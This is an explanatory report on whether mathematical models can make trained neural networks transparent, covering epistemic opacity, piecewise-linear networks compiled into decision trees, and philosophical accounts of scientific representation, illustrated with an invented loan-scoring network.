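# Scientific representation of trained neural networks: can mathematical models make their workings transparent to humans?

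## What is the question, and why does it arise for trained networks?

Scientific representation is the relation between a scientific model and the thing the model is about. Philosophers of science study it because so much research relies on models. Climatologists, for example, use equations to simulate the atmosphere, and economists reason about markets far simpler than any real one. Trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, are unusual things to model. People build them, and anyone who has the file can read every number in it, yet nobody can tell from the numbers alone how a large network works. So researchers have started to model networks, as they would a cell or a star, hoping that understanding the model will help people understand the network.

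### Networks and training

A network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. If the task is to name the animal in a photograph, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores for the possible answers. Layers of simple units connect the inputs to the outputs. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede 2023) describes the simplest design. Each unit receives a number from every unit in the previous layer, multiplies each number by the *weight* of that connection, and adds the products. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, commonly one that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which goes to the next layer.

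Suppose a unit receives the numbers 3 and 2 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Because this is negative, the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be 0.5, and the unit would pass on 0.5. No calculation in a network of this design is harder than this, but there are a great many of them. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

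Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the layout of units and layers), a set of data, an objective that measures how well the network does on the data, and a learning rule. The weights typically start out as random numbers. The rule then changes them step by step, in its simplest form like this:

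θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of all the weights after t steps, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η keeps the steps small. A weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.78 at a learning rate of 0.01. The computer updates every weight at once and repeats this for as many steps as the developers can afford or think useful.

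People choose all of these ingredients, but they do not choose the procedure that the finished network carries out. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". One of its examples is a network trained on Python code, which has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network could do this by remembering the first mark and repeating it, but no programmer wrote that rule into the network. If the network follows this rule, repeated small changes to the weights produced it.

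The same holds for the intermediate stages. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe how the first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second finds small arrangements of edges, and a third may combine these into parts of familiar objects. Engineers don't design these layers; the network learns them from data. *Deep Learning for AI*, by the same three researchers, contrasts this with an older approach to artificial intelligence in which people wrote the rules of inference by hand. A puzzled user of such a system could at least ask the author of a rule what it was for, which isn't possible with a weight because no person chose its value.

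### Opacity

Simon and colleagues find no unified scientific framework that explains how or why networks perform so well, even though experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient. Few fast-moving sciences, they say, have comparable access to their subject. They write that the obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity".

Philosophers mostly use "opacity" more broadly and count complexity as one of its causes. The usual definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t exactly when it has an epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all its epistemically relevant elements.

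On this definition, a process is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. A colleague with better training may find it clear, as may the same person a year later. Much depends on what counts as "epistemically relevant", which Humphreys leaves fairly open, saying that it will depend on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may take a certain step to be part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to need stating.

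This openness matters for networks. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications and additions, a person with a pencil can know all of them in a network of ten weights, but nobody can in a network of billions. One could also reasonably say that the relevant elements are the steps of the learned procedure, such as "find the opening quotation mark", and even a complete record of the arithmetic could leave those out. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone looking for the learned procedure in a printout of a large network's weights and activations would face the same difficulty.

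Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any human, or group of humans, to reproduce or understand in practice. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, report that other philosophers judge deep networks in much the same way: people cannot follow, within a reasonable time, the computations of training or those that lead from an input to an output. But in reply to two critics, Humphreys concedes that mathematicians might one day find an exact solution to equations that a computer must now solve numerically, and that the opacity would then disappear, even though human nature would not have changed. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, accordingly reads essential opacity as a practical condition in which the agent has no realistic way to overcome the limits that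 hold in the actual world. That reading seems right, and it leaves open whether new mathematics could remove a network's opacity as an exact solution would remove a simulation's.

Doboszewski and Elder mention other kinds of opacity, in which a system is a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because the user lacks technical training. Publishing the system would address the first problem, and training the user would address the second. The difficulty with trained networks remains even for an expert who has the whole file.

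### Models and their targets

Scientists have long used stand-ins to study things that are too large, remote or complicated to study directly. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, introduce the practice with a shipbuilder. After the Second World War, the owners of an ocean liner, the SS *Monterey*, judge it too slow for their route and want a new engine. Installing an engine to find out whether it is powerful enough would be expensive, so the shipbuilder makes a small version of the ship, pulls it through a tank of water at a known speed, and measures the resistance. The shipbuilder then has to translate this measurement of the small ship into a claim about the liner, which takes some knowledge of fluid mechanics because one cannot just multiply everything by the scale.

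The small ship is the *model* and the liner is the *target*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes as the part or aspect of the world that a representation is about. Drawing conclusions about the target by working on the model is called *surrogative reasoning*, a term the philosopher Chris Swoyer introduced in 1991. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, gives the even more everyday example of a traveller who learns which trains to take from a printed map of the London Underground, without having set foot in a station.

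A model can also consist of mathematics and an imagined scene. Nguyen and Frigg's second example is a film stunt in which a car has to jump across a half-open drawbridge. The planner imagines a perfect sphere that rolls up a slope in a vacuum and flies over a gap to a matching slope on the other side. Newton's laws then give the lowest speed at which the sphere gets across:

v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

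where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the bridge and α the angle of its two leaves. For a bridge 60 metres long with its leaves at 30 degrees, the formula gives about 9.5 metres per second. Nobody cares about the sphere. The planner wants to know about the car, which has air resistance and is not round, and so faces the same job of translation as the shipbuilder.

Suppose someone measured the angle wrongly and the leaves actually stand at 60 degrees. The sphere would then need about 18.4 metres per second, and a driver who trusted the first figure would land in the Thames. Nguyen and Frigg insist that the faulty model still represents the jump, though inaccurately. Contessa calls a surrogative inference *valid* if the user's way of reading the model licenses it, and *sound* if it is valid and its conclusion is also true of the target. The stunt planner's inference was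 valid but unsound. Contessa adds that a model represents a target only for some user or group of users. Most writers in the field agree, although they disagree about what the user has to do to make the model represent the target.

### Three uses of one word

The word "representation" can mislead here, because people who write about networks use it for several different relations. A network might, for instance, predict a basketball player's points per game from the player's height and age.

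Its middle layers may contain a pattern of activation that is strong for tall young players and that later layers use to produce the prediction. Researchers would call this pattern an *internal representation*. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a paper about the field that tries to uncover the mechanisms by which trained networks work, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take a representation to be a component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. They distinguish the *vehicle*, here the pattern of activation, from the *content*, here being tall and young, and complain that researchers use the field's favourite word, "feature", for both. They also note that many engineers use "representation" loosely, for any activation pattern between input and output, whether or not it has a clear function of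 this kind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets stricter conditions: the pattern must carry information, the network must use it, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent.

A basketball scout may use the whole network as a model of players. Its inputs and outputs then stand for the heights, ages and scores of real people, and the network is used like the small ship in the tank. Duede calls this the relational conception of representation, distinguishes it from the functional conception, which applies to activity inside the network, and blames a good deal of confusion on writers who mix up the two. Duede thinks networks do represent the world relationally, but only in the way that highly idealised models do.

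Another researcher wants to know how the network gets from height and age to its prediction, and writes a short equation to describe that process. The equation's target is the network, and players are involved only through the numbers the network receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats explanations of networks in general as *surrogate models*, which are simpler computational descriptions that researchers design to answer chosen causal questions about a target system.

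The scout uses the network as a model of basketball, while the researcher's equation is a model of the network, though both involve heights and scores. The difference shows when the network makes mistakes. If it overrates tall players, an equation that overrates them in the same way may be a good model of the network but is a poor model of basketball. An equation that corrected the mistake would serve the scout better but misdescribe the network. The rest of this report is about human-made models whose target is a trained network, such as the researcher's equation.

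### Stating the question

A person P wants to find out something about how a trained network N works. What must a model M be like for P to examine, analyse and interpret N by reasoning about M?

To examine N in this way, P must be able to see from M what some part of N does. To analyse N, P must be able to divide the process that leads from input to output into steps. In an earlier formulation that Greif quotes, Humphreys (2004) describes a process as transparent to an agent who can decompose it into modular steps that are methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination. To interpret N, P must also be able to say what the steps mean, for instance that one of them compares a player's height with an average.

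Whether N performs its task well is a separate question. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could establish the reliability of an opaque machine-learning method without examining how it works, so long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. They may well be right. P would then have grounds to trust N while knowing nothing about how it works, but the question about M would still be unanswered.

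M can fail P in two ways. It can be as hard to understand as N itself, as an equation with a billion terms would be. Or it can be easy to understand but wrong about N, so that P's inferences are valid but unsound, like the stunt planner's. Avoiding one failure tends to make the other more likely, because the obvious way to simplify a model is to leave things out, and anything left out may bear on what P wanted to know.

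*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* outlines a test for the second kind of failure. Researchers fix a range of causal questions, such as what N would output if a particular unit were held at zero. They compare the true answers for N with the answers from M, and a discrepancy function D expresses the difference as a number. Low discrepancy does not always single out one model, because incompatible surrogates can do equally well on the chosen questions. The calculation also leaves out P, so an exact duplicate of N would have zero discrepancy even though P would understand it no better than N.

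## If the network is already a formula, why is it not transparent?

One could object that a trained network is already transparent, because its file gives the whole formula, with no unknown terms and no step harder than simple arithmetic. An astronomer has to guess which equations govern a star and may guess wrong, but a network comes with its exact equation, so a further model M seems unnecessary.

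The objection is even stronger for a large class of networks. If every unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted sum, the network is *piecewise linear*, which means its graph consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Such a network is exactly equivalent to a list of simple rules.

### From units to rules

A unit of this kind is *on* when z is positive and *off* otherwise. Once someone knows which units are on for a given input, they can remove every "max" from the formula. Only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition remain, so all the layers combine into one linear formula, possibly with a constant added. The same formula holds for all inputs that switch on the same units, and a set of linear inequalities defines those inputs. Each on-off pattern therefore gives a rule of the form "if these inequalities hold, the output is this linear formula", and together these rules give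 the network's output for every input.

*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) gives a small example with two units, max(0, 3·max(0, x) + 2). Two units can have up to four on-off patterns, but only two occur here because the outer unit is always on, since its sum is at least 2. The network becomes transparent when written as two rules: the output is 2 when x is zero or less, and 3x + 2 when x is positive.

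### Ten folds

Now take a layer with two units, one of which adds a constant, −1/2, to its sum:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

For x between 0 and 1/2, only the first unit is on, and the output is 2x. Above 1/2, both are on, and the output is 2x − 4x + 2, or 2 − 2x. So the output climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) studies this function and describes its effect on a graph as folding. The layer acts as if it folded a strip of paper running from 0 to 1 in half, so that 0.3 and 0.7 lie on top of each other, and then stretched it back to its old length, which puts both at 0.6.

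Two such layers in a row give four linear pieces:

| Input x | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 4x |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2 − 4x |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 4x − 2 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 4 − 4x |

Each additional layer doubles the number of pieces. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), L folds produce 2^L − 1 bends, so ten layers with a total of 20 hidden units give 1,023 bends and 1,024 pieces.

The complete table for ten layers has a row for every interval of width 1/1,024. The input 0.3 falls in the row from 307/1,024 to 308/1,024, where the output is 308 − 1,024x, or 0.8. Folding gives the same result. The first fold takes 0.3 to 0.6, the second to 0.8, and the number then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 until the tenth fold leaves it at 0.8. The table and the sentence "fold ten times" are both exact, but the sentence takes a second to grasp, while hardly anyone could keep 1,024 rows in mind. The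 sentence also helps answer new questions, such as what happens if someone deletes a layer. The network would then fold nine times, whereas every row of the table would need recalculating.

Someone who studied the table for long enough might find that the output can also be described briefly as 1,024 times the distance from x to the nearest multiple of 1/512. This description is also exact, and it is quicker to use, but a person who knew only this could not say what the fourth layer does.

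*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the deep network is short because it reuses one small module. A network with a single hidden layer cannot do that. Each of its units adds at most one bend, so it would need at least 1,023 units. Telgarsky's theorem shows that the gap can be much wider. On a task with 2^43 points whose labels alternate, a deep network of 172 units makes no mistakes, while any network with two layers of up to 524,288 units each gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

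These results concern weights that a person chose. The theorem does not show that training would find the compact form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, and small changes to the weights can change the function a great deal. If the 2 and the 4 in every layer become 1 and 2, the first layer's output never exceeds 1/2, and each later layer passes it on unchanged. A calculation in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that the ten layers then amount to a single fold at half the height. The network has the same units and connections as before, but its function has 1,022 fewer pieces.

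### Compiling trained networks

Schlüter's program does this kind of rewriting for trained networks. It takes the units one at a time, adds a branch for "on" and a branch for "off", and checks whether any input could reach each branch. If none can, the program deletes the branch before extending it. The result is a decision tree. A reader starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no question at each node, and ends at a linear formula or a verdict.

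One test uses an invented bank whose past decisions favoured men. Under the rule behind the data, a 50-year-old man needs an income of $52,000 for an even chance of a loan, and a 50-year-old woman needs $60,000. Schlüter trained 50 networks on such data, each with ten hidden units and with age, income and gender as inputs, and compiled each network into one tree for men and one for women. With gender fixed, only age and income remain as inputs, so each tree can be drawn as a map of approvals and refusals. The maps show the bias in all 50 networks. This is close to the best result exact rewriting can give, because the surrogate is faithful and a person can see the answer.

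The next network, still small by current standards, predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. It has eight inputs, 40 hidden units in four layers, and about 440 weights and constants. Forty units have 2^40 on-off patterns, roughly a trillion. After Schlüter restricted the inputs to a plausible range and pruned the branches, the tree for men had 81,803 nodes and the tree for women 10,789. The tree that compares the sexes has 808,713 nodes.

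The translation, which was meant to make the network clearer, is far longer than the original. The original weights would fit on a few pages, but at 50 nodes to the page, the tree for men would fill more than 1,600 pages and the comparison more than 16,000. Schlüter therefore looks at slices. Each slice takes a real person's data, varies two of the inputs, and maps where the prediction would change if only the person's sex were different. In the worst slice, which varied age and weekly working hours, the prediction changed across 72 per cent of the area. This finding is exact and useful, but it answers one question that somebody thought to ask, and gives little idea of how the network gets from census data to a prediction in general. Schlüter does not claim that it does, and puts the understanding of the people concerned outside the scope of the thesis.

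Another drawback of the tree is that it omits the hidden layers, as the table of 1,024 pieces omitted the folds. Schlüter counts omitting the layers as a gain, because people find their distributed, non-linear encoding so hard to read. But if the census network reuses a procedure from one layer to the next, nobody will find it in the tree without a lot of extra work.

### Is size the whole problem?

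Under a practical test of transparency that Zachary Lipton proposed in 2018, a person should be able to take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton applied the test even to models with a reputation for being readable, and thought that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact network. Whether Schlüter's trees pass depends on what one has to step through. A single prediction takes a few dozen questions, which is manageable, but stepping through a whole tree is hopeless.

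The ten-fold network easily passes Lipton's test, as the calculation for 0.3 showed. But a person could do that arithmetic correctly, get 0.8, and never notice that the network folds anything. Stepping through the calculation is therefore not enough for P to analyse and interpret N.

In a 2023 analysis, Søgaard asks what makes neural networks opaque. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. Søgaard takes five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity and adds each in turn to a model people can already read, such as a small decision tree, to see whether it becomes opaque. Stein and Raidl use this analysis as a point of comparison in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026).

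| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: quantities in place of discrete symbols | No | No |
| Non-linearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality: hidden units with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learning from small batches in some order | No | Yes, unless the order is sure to make no difference |

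Søgaard supports most of the negative answers with everyday cases. Tax systems with thresholds are non-linear, yet people understand them. A hidden unit that combines several inputs is no stranger than the concept of mass, which we can calculate by multiplying volume by density. Søgaard then conjectures that no small network is inference-opaque, but admits there is no proof that size is the only cause.

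The folding network is a problem for this view because it shows that size alone does not make a network opaque. A network that folds a million times has two million hidden units, and nobody could step through it. But its description is only one word longer than "fold ten times", and someone who has that description knows how the network works. The view is convincing for the problems Søgaard's argument relies on, which have no compact solution, such as judging a very long film review in which thousands of words each count for a little.

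Conversely, rescaling the weights can disguise the ten folds. If we multiply the weight and constant that go into a unit by 3 and divide the weights that come out by 3, the network computes exactly what it did before, because max(0, 3z) = 3·max(0, z). Using a different factor for each of the 20 units can make every layer look different. The network is no bigger, and a person can still step through it, but the folds are much harder to spot. This isn't a decisive counterexample to Søgaard's conjecture, since an expert who plotted the output would see 512 identical teeth and might well guess the rest. Still, it suggests that what matters for P is whether anyone has found a short description that is true of the network, not how many weights the network has.

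### Content that nobody knows how to extract

In 2009, Humphreys defined opacity in terms of computations too long and fast for people to follow. Humphreys later described a different difficulty, *representational opacity*, which Ratti (2026) reconstructs in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A representation is *implicit* if finding out what it refers to requires some inference or transformation. In the stunt planner's formula, l simply stands for the length of the bridge, but Humphreys finds that in a deep network, often "the methods for making the required inferences are unknown". The representations are also *distributed*, meaning that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps represent many features.

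The folding network has harmless implicit content. After the first layer, the value 0.6 means that x is 0.3 from the nearer end of the strip. Anyone who knows about the fold can work this out by halving, but without that knowledge a reader can't tell what 0.6 means. Someone reading a record of every activation in a large network has the same problem with millions of values.

This opacity need not be permanent. The Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* explains how a suitable transformation maps the activity in an image network's layers back to pixels, revealing the edges and combinations of edges that LeCun and colleagues described. Those representations were implicit until somebody worked out the transformation. But in 2017 Humphreys and Alvarado wondered whether some representations might be permanently unknowable because they match no familiar concept. That could be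 so, but the lack of a familiar concept is weak evidence for it, because scientists regularly coin new ones.

Humphreys and Søgaard suggest different remedies. If the problem is size, the remedy is a smaller summary, which Søgaard expects to lose some faithfulness as it gets shorter. If the problem is a missing method of translation, finding one might involve no loss of accuracy, as with the disguised folds, where undoing the scaling factors recovers an exact description. Real networks probably need both remedies, in proportions that nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

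Ratti argues against Humphreys that opacity hinders only some scientific goals. Biologists can check a network's classification of tumours against clinical and laboratory measurements, although they cannot use the network to explain how cancer works. The point is fair, but like the astronomers' independent checks, it does not answer P's question.

### The opacity of learning

Stein and Raidl examine training rather than the finished network. They use *learning opacity* to mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of related phenomena, such as whether training converges and how fast. This is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the weights. Researchers have full access to the update rule, the data and the code, but Stein and Raidl argue that learning is still opaque because training is a complex system, as weather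 and ecosystems are.

They point to three properties of training. First, it is sensitive to how it starts. They cite experiments in which a network learned when its initial random weights were drawn one way but not when they were drawn another. Second, it involves feedback, because each step changes the weights, which changes the gradient that sets the next step. Third, it is sensitive to the data. In one study they cite, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

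Repeatedly folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretching it back to full length shows why a complete rule may be of little help in predicting its results. Ten folds send 0.300 to 0.8 but 0.301 to 0.224. The rule is simple, but finding where a given input ends up more or less requires doing the calculation. Something similar seems to hold for training, where practitioners often have to guess a good starting scheme, then adjust it by trial and error.

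Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation and that some of it may be irreducible, because networks without the properties that cause it would learn in a fundamentally different way. The first claim seems too strong, since part of their case rests on what a scientist can anticipate without exact calculation, and that surely depends on the scientist. To make progress despite any irreducible opacity, they suggest describing training in less detail, as scientists do with other complex systems.

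It is also unclear how much of this applies to N once training has ended. Søgaard points out that randomly drawn weights could, with a tiny probability, produce exactly the same network as training did. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand, although one had learned nothing. So a training process that is hard to understand does not by itself make the finished network hard to understand. Stein and Raidl expect that understanding learning better would help people understand what networks have learned, and in practice it probably would. For example, someone who knew that a certain kind of training tends to produce repeated layers would look for a fold before compiling a table.

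## What makes something a model of a network?

A short description can be true or false of a network only if it is about that network. "Fold ten times" was obviously about its network, because the network's formula appeared next to it. It is less obvious that people's rough summaries of large networks in everyday use are about those networks.

Take an invented bank that scores loan applications with a network of several million weights. The network receives 60 numbers about an applicant and returns a score from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to everyone who scores 60 or more. An analyst who cannot follow the calculation studies a pile of past scores and writes a decision tree in five lines:

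1. If income is below $30,000 a year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if debts are below 40 per cent of income, approve.
4. Otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

This tree matches the network's decision on 93 of every 100 applications, so unlike Schlüter's trees it is not an exact rewriting. It is also wrong about home ownership, though the analyst does not know this. Home ownership has almost no effect on the network's score, but the applicant's postcode has a large effect, and homeowners happen to be common in the postcodes that score well. The analyst offers the five lines as a model of the network. What makes them a model of it, rather than a lending policy that somebody wrote down?

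### Saying so

Perhaps a model represents a network just because an analyst says it does. The philosophers Callender and Cohen argued in 2006 that a person can make one thing represent another by deciding that it does, and gave the example of a salt shaker that stands for Madagascar. On their view, only mental representation, the way thoughts are about things, needs a serious philosophical theory, and all other representation, including by models, derives from it. In Nguyen and Frigg's formulation, a model M represents a target T if and only if a user stipulates that M represents T.

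The tree meets the definition as soon as the analyst says "let this stand for the network". But the analyst's coffee mug could meet it the same way, and nobody can learn anything about the network from a mug, just as nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from a salt shaker chosen to stand for it. Someone could infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique because the shaker is to the right of the pepper mill, but only after deciding what the pepper mill stands for and what "right" means, and the definition includes neither decision.

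Callender and Cohen reply that some representations are more useful than others, but that usefulness is a practical matter and doesn't affect whether something represents. Their reply is consistent, but it leaves unexplained why the analyst can learn from the tree and not from the mug, which is what P, the person who wants to understand the network, cares about.

### Being alike

The tree produces nearly the same outputs as the network, and the mug produces none. So perhaps a model represents its target by being similar to it.

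The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised two objections to this idea. First, similarity is symmetric and everything is similar to itself, so the network would also be a model of the tree, and each would be a model of itself. Second, any two things are alike in some way. The mug and the network, for instance, both belong to the bank. Counting only relevant similarities rules out the mug but not other unwanted cases. If a rival bank's network happened to approve almost the same people, the tree would resemble it in the relevant respect, although the analyst has never heard of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mass-produced laptops, which are deliberately made alike but don't represent one another.

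Ronald Giere, who defended the similarity view, therefore later added the user to it. In his revised version, a person uses M to represent part of the world for some purpose, and hypothesizes in which respects and to what degree the two are similar. The analyst might hypothesize that the tree and the network agree on at least 95 of every 100 applications. The analyst's use of the tree to represent the network gives the relation a direction, from tree to network. Giere's version also allows for error, because the tree remains a model of the network even though the hypothesis is false (the true figure is 93).

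The objection to this version is that the analyst's use of the tree, rather than similarity, now makes it a model. Giere came close to granting this when he called similarity "the most important way, but probably not the only way" in which models represent. Similarity seems better suited to measuring how good a model is. Bueno and French, two critics of Suárez, defend it in roughly that role. They argue that if a model had nothing in common with its target, its success would be a miracle.

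Michael Weisberg has turned the idea into a calculation. The user lists the attributes and mechanisms of the model and the target, gives each a weight, and compares what the two share with what they do not. In a simplified version, the score is the weight of the shared items divided by the weight of all the items. Suppose the user lists ten facts about the network's verdicts, nine of which are also true of the tree, and five facts about how the network reaches them, one of which is also true of the tree. The tree scores 0.9 if only verdicts count, 0.2 if only mechanism counts, and 10/15, or about 0.67, if all the facts have equal weight. The score depends on what P wants to know, which seems right, though it means the weights have to come from P rather than from the calculation.

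Wendy Parker pointed out a more technical problem with Weisberg's method. The method counts properties as shared only if they are identical. If the network's scores drop at an income of $30,500, the tree's threshold of $30,000 counts as a mismatch, just as $90,000 would. Khosrowi has suggested fixing this by letting "sharing" a property sometimes mean having one that is close enough.

### Drawing conclusions

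Other philosophers start from what people do with models. In 1997, R. I. G. Hughes divided the use of a model into three steps. In *denotation*, the user lets the model stand for the target, as a name stands for its bearer. In *demonstration*, the user works out a result within the model. In *interpretation*, the user turns that result into a claim about the target.

Suppose an applicant earns $45,000, has missed no payments, owes half a year's income and rents a flat. The analyst lets the tree stand for the network, follows its lines down to the fifth, and reaches "refuse". This result is only a fact about the tree. The analyst then interprets it as a prediction that the network will score this applicant below 60.

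Hughes said little about how interpretation works, and offered the three steps as things to look for when examining a model, not as a definition. That modest aim is the best defence of the account. But with networks a great deal depends on interpretation, the third step. One analyst may conclude only that the tree predicts the network's verdicts. Another may also conclude that the applicant would have got the loan if they had owned a home, which is probably false, since the score depends on the postcode. Both let the tree stand for the same network and follow its lines correctly, but they disagree about what they can infer from it.

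Mauricio Suárez's *inferentialism* (2004) sets two conditions for A to represent B. First, A's *representational force* must point towards B, meaning that A leads competent and informed users to think of B. Second, A must allow such users to draw specific inferences about B. The floppy disk icon in a word processor meets the first condition, because people who know computers take it to mean "save", but not the second, because nobody can work out from the picture how saving works. The mug also fails the second condition, while the tree meets both.

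Critics complain that this leaves the main thing unexplained. Contessa, for example, finds it mysterious how users draw the inferences. Suárez answers that there is nothing deeper to find. He treats "represents" as some philosophers treat "true", as a word with no hidden nature for a theory to uncover. In his view, the norms of each scientific practice determine which inferences a model allows. That is easier to accept where the norms are old and settled, as with maps. With a surrogate tree, P would want guidance on whether one may read its lines as the network's reasons.

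Contessa tries to supply the missing explanation. The London Underground's logo and its map both denote the Underground, but a traveller can plan a journey only with the map because, according to Contessa, the traveller interprets the map in terms of the Underground. In the most common kind of interpretation, the user takes the model M to denote the target T, and pairs the relevant objects, properties and relations in M one-to-one with those in T. Anything that a user interprets in terms of a target is an *epistemic representation* of it, meaning a representation that people can reason with. It is completely *faithful* if every conclusion that the interpretation licenses is true of the target.

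For the loan tree, some of the pairing is easy. "Income" pairs with the input that carries the applicant's income, and "refuse" pairs with a score below 60. Line 4 is harder, because there may be nothing in the network for it to pair with. Shech raises the general objection that if the paired items have to exist in the target, it is hard to see how a model could be wrong about what the target contains. Nguyen and Frigg answer that the objection depends on a very strict reading of Contessa, and that Díez's later version of the account avoids it.

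A simpler option is to interpret only the inputs and the verdicts and treat the order of the lines as a convenience. The tree then represents the network's verdicts but not its steps. Contessa's account is useful here because it requires the analyst to decide whether the tree represents those steps.

### Five conditions on an inference

An interpretation specifies which conclusions to draw, but not whether there is good reason to believe them. *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto* (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, 2022) bases its whole account on good reasons. It defines M as representing T exactly when M supports conclusions that answer questions about T and are justified by scientific standards. A conclusion is justified when it meets five conditions.

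| Condition | What it requires | The loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Conclusions drawn from M answer relevant questions about T | The analyst wants to know whom the network will turn down |
| Characterisation | Users have interpreted the parts of M appropriately for the inquiry | "Refuse" means a score below 60 |
| Measurement | Measurements of T have reliably supplied M's values | The $30,000 and the 40 per cent come from a good sample of the network's scores |
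| Derivation | The result follows from M, so interpreted and measured | The analyst has followed the lines correctly |
| No defeaters | No fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | For example, nobody has retrained the network since |

The conditions depend on one another. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord put relevance first because people's questions determine which simplifications they can tolerate and which objections matter. Interpretation and measurement together make a derivation possible, and the absence of defeaters lets us draw conclusions about the world from the model. Measurement matters only when the answer depends on particular numbers, as it does here.

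It helps to attach the conditions to single inferences rather than to the tree as a whole, because the tree can justify one conclusion about the network and not another. The analyst has fair grounds for using it to predict whether the network will turn down a given applicant. But because of the fact about postcodes, the tree can't justify any explanation of the decision that relies on line 4.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord try to explain modeling without assuming any prior relation between model and target, not even denotation. They reverse the usual order of explanation by explaining such relations in terms of inferences. On their view, calling the tree a model of the network means endorsing a body of justified inferences from the tree to the network. Claiming that line 4 denotes something in the network means licensing inferences about that thing, beginning with the inference that it exists.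 An analyst who claims that line 4 denotes a check on home ownership should therefore give the bank evidence for this, but in this case would not find any.

Sartori argues in *Smugglers of reference* that the account tacitly relies on denotation. Interpreting "income" as yearly income connects the tree with a concept, but not with any particular network. We also have to settle what T is before we can judge whether an answer is relevant to T or whether a simplification is tolerable.

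Khalifa, Millson and Risjord anticipated this kind of charge, which they call the *smuggling objection*. They reply that the five conditions use only ordinary language. The analyst's words "our scoring network" refer to the network, they say, but reference by words differs from denotation by a model. The conclusions are about that network because the analyst describes it while building the tree. Sartori answers that repeatedly mentioning the target while building the model is strong evidence that denotation is involved.

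Both sides accept that the analyst's words pick out the network, and that the tree gets its subject matter in the process. They disagree about whether to call the result denotation, but this seems to be largely a choice of words.

Two of Sartori's other objections are harder to settle that way. One is that "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; so Socrates is mortal" meets all five conditions, at least on a generous reading, although it would be odd to call it a model of Socrates. The other is that a hammer lets us justifiably infer a good deal about hands, nails and the society that made it. Similarly, the round numbers in the tree support inferences about the analyst's habits. If justified inference were enough to make something a model, the tree would be a model of the analyst as well as of the network.

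Khalifa, Millson and Risjord could answer that the inquiry's questions are about the network, not the analyst. That is sensible, but it means the questions already have a subject before any inference begins, which is what Sartori argued.

### Which network, which version, which behaviour?

Suppose that the analyst wrote the tree in January and that the bank retrains the network in March. For an applicant who earns $28,000, the tree and the January network both give "refuse", but the March network gives a score of 64. The tree is therefore right about this applicant if it denotes the January network, but wrong if it denotes the March one. Nothing in its five lines determines which version it denotes, so the analyst's use of the tree has to determine that. Without denotation, the question of whether the tree is correct would have no answer.

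Nguyen and Frigg point out that a model can represent a type rather than a single thing, as a model of hydrogen represents hydrogen atoms in general. The tree could represent one file on one server, every copy of that file, or whatever networks the bank's training procedure tends to produce. The last claim is much stronger than the others, and the analyst would have to train several networks to support it.

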